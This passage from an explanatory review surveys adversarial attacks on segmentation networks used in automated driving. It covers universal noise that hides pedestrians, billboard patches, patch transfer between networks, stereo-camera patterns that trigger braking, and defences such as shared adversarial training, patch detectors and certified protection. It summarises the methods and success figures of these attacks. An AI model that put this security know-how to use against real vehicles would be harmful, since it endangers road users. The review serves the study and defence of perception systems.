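Three of the four researchers who developed the attack also worked on a defence. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) started from ordinary adversarial training, which uses new noise for each training image. Per-image attacks do at least as much damage as universal ones, because an attacker who can choose different noise for every image can also choose the same noise for all of them. Training against per-image attacks therefore gives the network more protection than it needs against universal ones, and this excess protection lowers its accuracy on clean images.

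Training directly against universal noise would be far too slow, because it would require recomputing the noise on many images before every weight update. Mummadi and colleagues instead split each training batch into groups and computed one pattern per group from the group's averaged gradient. Larger groups produce patterns closer to universal noise, and the total computation stays about the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

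For Cityscapes, they used groups of five images and the same Mönchengladbach target. They then searched for the smallest noise limit at which an attack made at least 95% of pixels match the target. For untargeted noise, they required 95% of pixels to be wrong.

| Training | IoU on clean images | ε, universal, static target | ε, universal, untargeted | ε, per image, static target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
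| Ordinary | 49.3% | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Adversarial | about 45% | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | about 45% | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

After shared training, a universal attack needs more than five times as much noise. At a limit of 111.7, nearly half the full colour range, the pattern visibly dominates the photograph. These values are for the weakest successful noise that Mummadi and colleagues found in tests on 16 images, so a better attack might need less.

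Shared training lowers IoU by about four percentage points and protects less against per-image noise than ordinary adversarial training does. Mummadi and colleagues offered a plausible reason for the weaker protection. Per-image noise can both add traces of the target scene and blur real edges, whereas universal noise can only add traces, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be. Shared training therefore mainly teaches the network to ignore added traces.

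They gave training times only for CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. One pass through the data took 189 seconds, the same as ordinary adversarial training. Two earlier defences against universal noise took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds. On Cityscapes they took five attack steps before each update, so training required at least six times as many gradient computations as normal.

The Cityscapes tests cover the static target and untargeted noise but not the dynamic target, so the paper does not show how much shared training helps against noise that removes only the people.

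Repairs that take less compute have helped less. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final part of SAM3 on clean and noisy images. Its score on clean images held up, at 60.6, but its score under the original noise rose only from 18.7 to 20.8. When they computed new noise for the retrained model, it scored 32.3. An attacker could still use the original noise, so the 32.3 reflects a weak second attack more than a robust model.

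## What the results mean for automated driving

The workshop paper doesn't mention driving. In the longer paper, Metzen and colleagues described an attacker who hides all pedestrians to deceive an emergency braking system but leaves the rest of the segmentation map looking ordinary. In a moving car, a program is more likely than a person to check for implausible maps, but an ordinary-looking street would help the attacker get past a program too.

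With universal noise, an attacker does not need to know each image in advance, but Metzen and colleagues left the other requirements of a physical attack to later work. They identified the main obstacle as their method's need for precise control over the digital image that reaches the network. They wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on an automated driving system.

The danger of this scenario depends on how many other networks share the weakness, whether an attack can still work when captured by a camera, and whether a wrong segmentation map changes what the car does.

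### Other networks and stronger attacks

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight architectures on Cityscapes and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled internet photographs. They used noise limits from 0.25 to 32, and every network made errors even at 0.25. This shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker could not save such an image as a normal photograph, because ordinary image files store whole numbers and rounding would erase noise that weak.

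Networks built on ResNet were generally more robust than those built on VGG16, an older image classifier, although the gap narrowed under iterative attacks because no network did well. PSPNet was the most accurate on clean photographs, but DeepLab v2, which processes each image at several sizes, kept a higher IoU at every noise limit. Network size made little difference. E-Net, whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes, was affected about as much as Dilated-Net, whose weights take up 512.6 megabytes, so the small networks that suit a car's computer are not obviously a worse choice. Arnab and colleagues also found that transforming an image before segmenting it makes the noise less effective, but only marginally if the attacker allows for the transformation.

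Other researchers then trained networks to resist adversarial noise. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) suspected that weak tests had made these networks look better than they were. They ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. At ε = 8, the pixel accuracy of normally trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks on Cityscapes fell from about 93% to 0%. Networks trained on half clean and half adversarial images fell to 0.04% or less, although earlier papers had reported some of these networks as robust.

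Training on adversarial images alone made the network more robust to attack but much less accurate on clean images. The best PSPNet trained this way labelled 69.8% of pixels correctly under attack. Its mean IoU on clean images was 31.2%, compared with 66.3% for the normal network.

Attacks that try to make a network misclassify every pixel show how fragile segmentation networks are, but they don't show how many of those networks would let an attacker remove the pedestrians from the predicted segmentation while keeping the street.

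Halmosi and colleagues also found that, on PASCAL VOC, the most robust networks tended to keep large objects and lose small ones. In one printed example, the attack deleted the small birds completely but left more of a large one. This bias doesn't show in the usual IoU, so they also averaged the score image by image. A distant pedestrian is a small object too, so the same bias would be dangerous on the road. However, they did not test these networks on Cityscapes, and the robust networks they did test there showed no such gap between the two averages.

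Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, found that much weaker noise is enough. Like Metzen and colleagues in 2017, they wanted to stop the attack from spending its effort on pixels that it had already changed. With p as the probability of the correct class, they replaced the ordinary loss, −log p, with

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The slope of this loss is the ordinary slope multiplied by p^(1−q). At q = 0 the factor is p, so a pixel with p = 0.9 keeps 90% of its ordinary slope and a pixel with p = 0.01 keeps 1%. The attack starts at q = −2, which favours the pixels that are hardest to change, and gradually raises q to 1, which gives the ordinary loss.

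They tested a standard PSPNet and one trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training, on Cityscapes:

| ε | Standard, pixel accuracy | Standard, mean IoU | DDC-AT, pixel accuracy | DDC-AT, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3% | 68.6% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 5.6% | 62.9% | 32.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

DDC-AT is one of the methods that failed almost completely at ε = 8 in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. It protects the network only against changes of less than one colour unit. With the ordinary loss and the same 300 steps, the DDC-AT network would have seemed more robust, with 16.2% of pixels still correct at ε = 1. An older attack that ignores pixels the network already gets wrong was stronger than the new loss here, reducing the figure to 2.7%. But Matyasko and colleagues' new loss had the best average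 rank over all 21 combinations of network, dataset and noise limit.

Segmentation networks other than FCN-8s are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training has not removed this weakness without a heavy loss of accuracy. All of these results assume an attacker who has white-box access to the network and adds noise directly to the digital image.

### Through the camera

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) objected to that last assumption in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*. They argued that an attacker who controls the digital image inside a car may have more effective ways to attack the system than fooling its segmentation network. They instead studied adversarial patches, which an attacker could put on a billboard without touching the car.

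The same Pisa group, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, had begun this work in an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They tested patches on stored images, in a driving simulator and on a real street, concentrating on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for live video. They compared these patches with one of random colours, since any patch does some damage just by covering part of the street.

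On Cityscapes images, a patch of 300 by 600 pixels covers about 9% of the picture. Replacing a random patch with an adversarial one lowered mean IoU from 60% to 38% for ICNet, from 54% to 19% for BiSeNet and from 65% to 45% for DDRNet. For PSPNet, which is too slow for automated driving, it fell from 67% to 1%. These adversarial patches were computed to tolerate some change in position and size. Patches without that tolerance reduced the networks' performance on the stored images even more.

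The ranking of the patches reversed in CARLA, a 3D street simulator. Nesti and colleagues put the patches on billboards of 3.75 by 7.5 metres at three places in a simulated town. The patches without tolerance lowered mean IoU by at most two percentage points. Patches tailored to each billboard's exact position lowered it by 13 points in two of the nine combinations of network and place, and by two to six points in the other seven. A strong result on stored images is therefore a poor guide to a patch's effect on a street, even a simulated one.

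For the real street, they printed a one-by-two-metre poster and filmed it from the dashboard of a car driving towards it. The poster changed a sizeable area of ICNet's map around itself but left distant parts unchanged. The effect grew as the car approached. Rossolini and colleagues later compared the frames with copies in which they had painted the poster white. In the more distant frames that they judged acceptable, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster had changed class. The test was small, with one network and one poster. They needed a street corner quiet enough to be safe and where the network already worked well, and they could not control the weather.

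In a test similar to the 2017 scenario, they also tried to make pedestrians disappear by pasting patches into Cityscapes images, using the same nearest-neighbour filling as Fischer and colleagues. The table gives the IoU of the pedestrian class at the start and end of each computation.

| Patches computed for | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 48% → 19% | 56% → 30% | 65% → 26% |
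| Many images | 76% → 73% | 85% → 70% | 89% → 88% |

An attacker on a real street needs the second kind, and it barely worked on two of the three networks. Rossolini and colleagues call these values only indicative, because the number and position of pedestrians differ from image to image. Still, the effect is much smaller than that of universal noise, which hid 92% of person pixels. A likely reason is that noise over the whole image also covers the people, where the workshop experiment had found it especially important, while a patch has to change predictions for people elsewhere in the scene.

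Road was an easier target than pedestrians. A single pair of patches that worked across many images made DDRNet label road as sidewalk, and the IoU of the road class fell from 98% to 12%. On BiSeNet it fell to 37%, and on ICNet only to 94%. A car that mistakes the road ahead for a sidewalk might well stop or swerve, so a patch could cause trouble without hiding a pedestrian.

The attacker also has to know which network the car uses. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch for each of seven networks and tried every patch on all seven. Each patch was 200 by 200 pixels, about 2% of a Cityscapes image. The patches lowered the mean IoU of the networks they were computed for by between 3.5 percentage points (ICNet) and 38.5 (BiSeNetV2). On the other networks, the drop was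 never more than about a quarter of a point, even among three sizes of the same design. The universal noise from 2017 transferred far better, at least for disrupting PSPNet. Computing a patch on two networks at once, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, improves transfer somewhat.

One result from Shekhar and colleagues weakens the reassuring finding that patches do only local damage. Six of their networks were convolutional, and in the printed examples the damage stayed mostly near the patch. The seventh, SegFormer, is a transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of an image can influence each other directly. The patch made SegFormer label sky and trees near the edge of the picture as building. The Pisa group tested only convolutional networks, so their conclusion may not apply to cars that use transformers.

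### Detecting patches and proving robustness

Effective patches tend to produce unusually strong signals inside a network. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector that adds up these signals and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which takes little extra computing time. They then computed new patches meant to fool both the network and the detector. The detector caught the most harmful ones, and those that escaped did little more damage than random colours. It was less reliable on the real street, where it flagged frames taken close to the poster but missed one in which the poster had visibly changed several areas of the map.

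A detector like this has been shown to work only in the tests its makers thought of. In 2023, Metzen co-authored a stricter kind of protection with Yatsura and others, a certified defence for segmentation. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that holds for every possible pattern on a patch up to a given size, though usually for only some of a network's predictions. Many of them mask one part of the image at a time and rerun the network for each mask, which adds computing time. Rossolini and colleagues judged most of the masking methods available in 2022 too slow for live driving, though those methods were mainly for image classifiers and object detectors.

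### From a wrong map to a wrong manoeuvre

A single frame does not normally make a car brake. A tracking program combines detections over time, a planner decides what to do, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. An error in one frame can disappear at any of these stages. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and others (not the team that attacked SAM3). In that study, attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle once the test included tracking, planning and control.

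A high miss rate alone does not mean that the car fails to react. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 70% of frames, independently each time, and the camera records 17 frames per second, as the Cityscapes camera did. The chance of missing the pedestrian in every frame for a full second would be 0.7 to the power of 17, or about 0.2%. Real misses are not independent, because consecutive frames look alike and the same attack acts on all of them, so the true figure would be higher.

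Some attacks do affect a vehicle's steering. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Sato and others in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. Those systems steer continuously from camera images, which may leave later stages less opportunity to correct an error.

Nguyen and colleagues used small research vehicles for their own experiments, which follow a marked track at one to two metres per second. A network takes a camera image and outputs a point to steer towards. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, and they ran each attack ten times. They measured how far the steering command moved from its average in runs without an attack.

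| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the network's output | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Adversarial noise, computed on the vehicle | 0.42 | 68.5% drop |
| Fake lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Discarding camera frames | below 0.1 | 74.8% drop |

The figure for adversarial noise should be read with caution. The stated noise limit corresponds to about 57 on the scale from 0 to 255, nearly six times the limit that Metzen and colleagues usually used. From a random starting point, the ten small steps together could move each value by only a tenth of that limit, so much of the noise was random. Computing the noise on the vehicle's processor also slowed the control loop to less than a third of its normal rate, and the late steering commands may account for part of the deviation.

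Overwriting the output had the largest effect and needed almost no computing time. This supports Rossolini and colleagues' objection that someone with access to a car's software has better options than adversarial noise. Of the attacks in the table, only the projector attack works from outside the vehicle. The experiments involved no pedestrians and no segmentation, and the vehicles had no second sensor to check the camera against.

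The clearest case of an outside attack that changes what a vehicle does is from September 2026 and targets a different part of the system. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images of the same scene. Simple repeating patterns distorted the estimate without any adversarial machine learning. With one commercial camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular automated driving framework. In CARLA, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

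Making a car brake is probably easier than preventing it from braking. A short false alarm can be enough to trigger an emergency stop, whereas an attack that hides a pedestrian has to work for most of the car's approach. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes about 2.7 seconds to cover 30 metres, or 46 frames at 17 frames per second. The braking test therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone could keep a pedestrian hidden for that long. The other distortion that Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured is closer to the 2017 scenario, because a system that places a pedestrian 20 metres too far away may brake too late.
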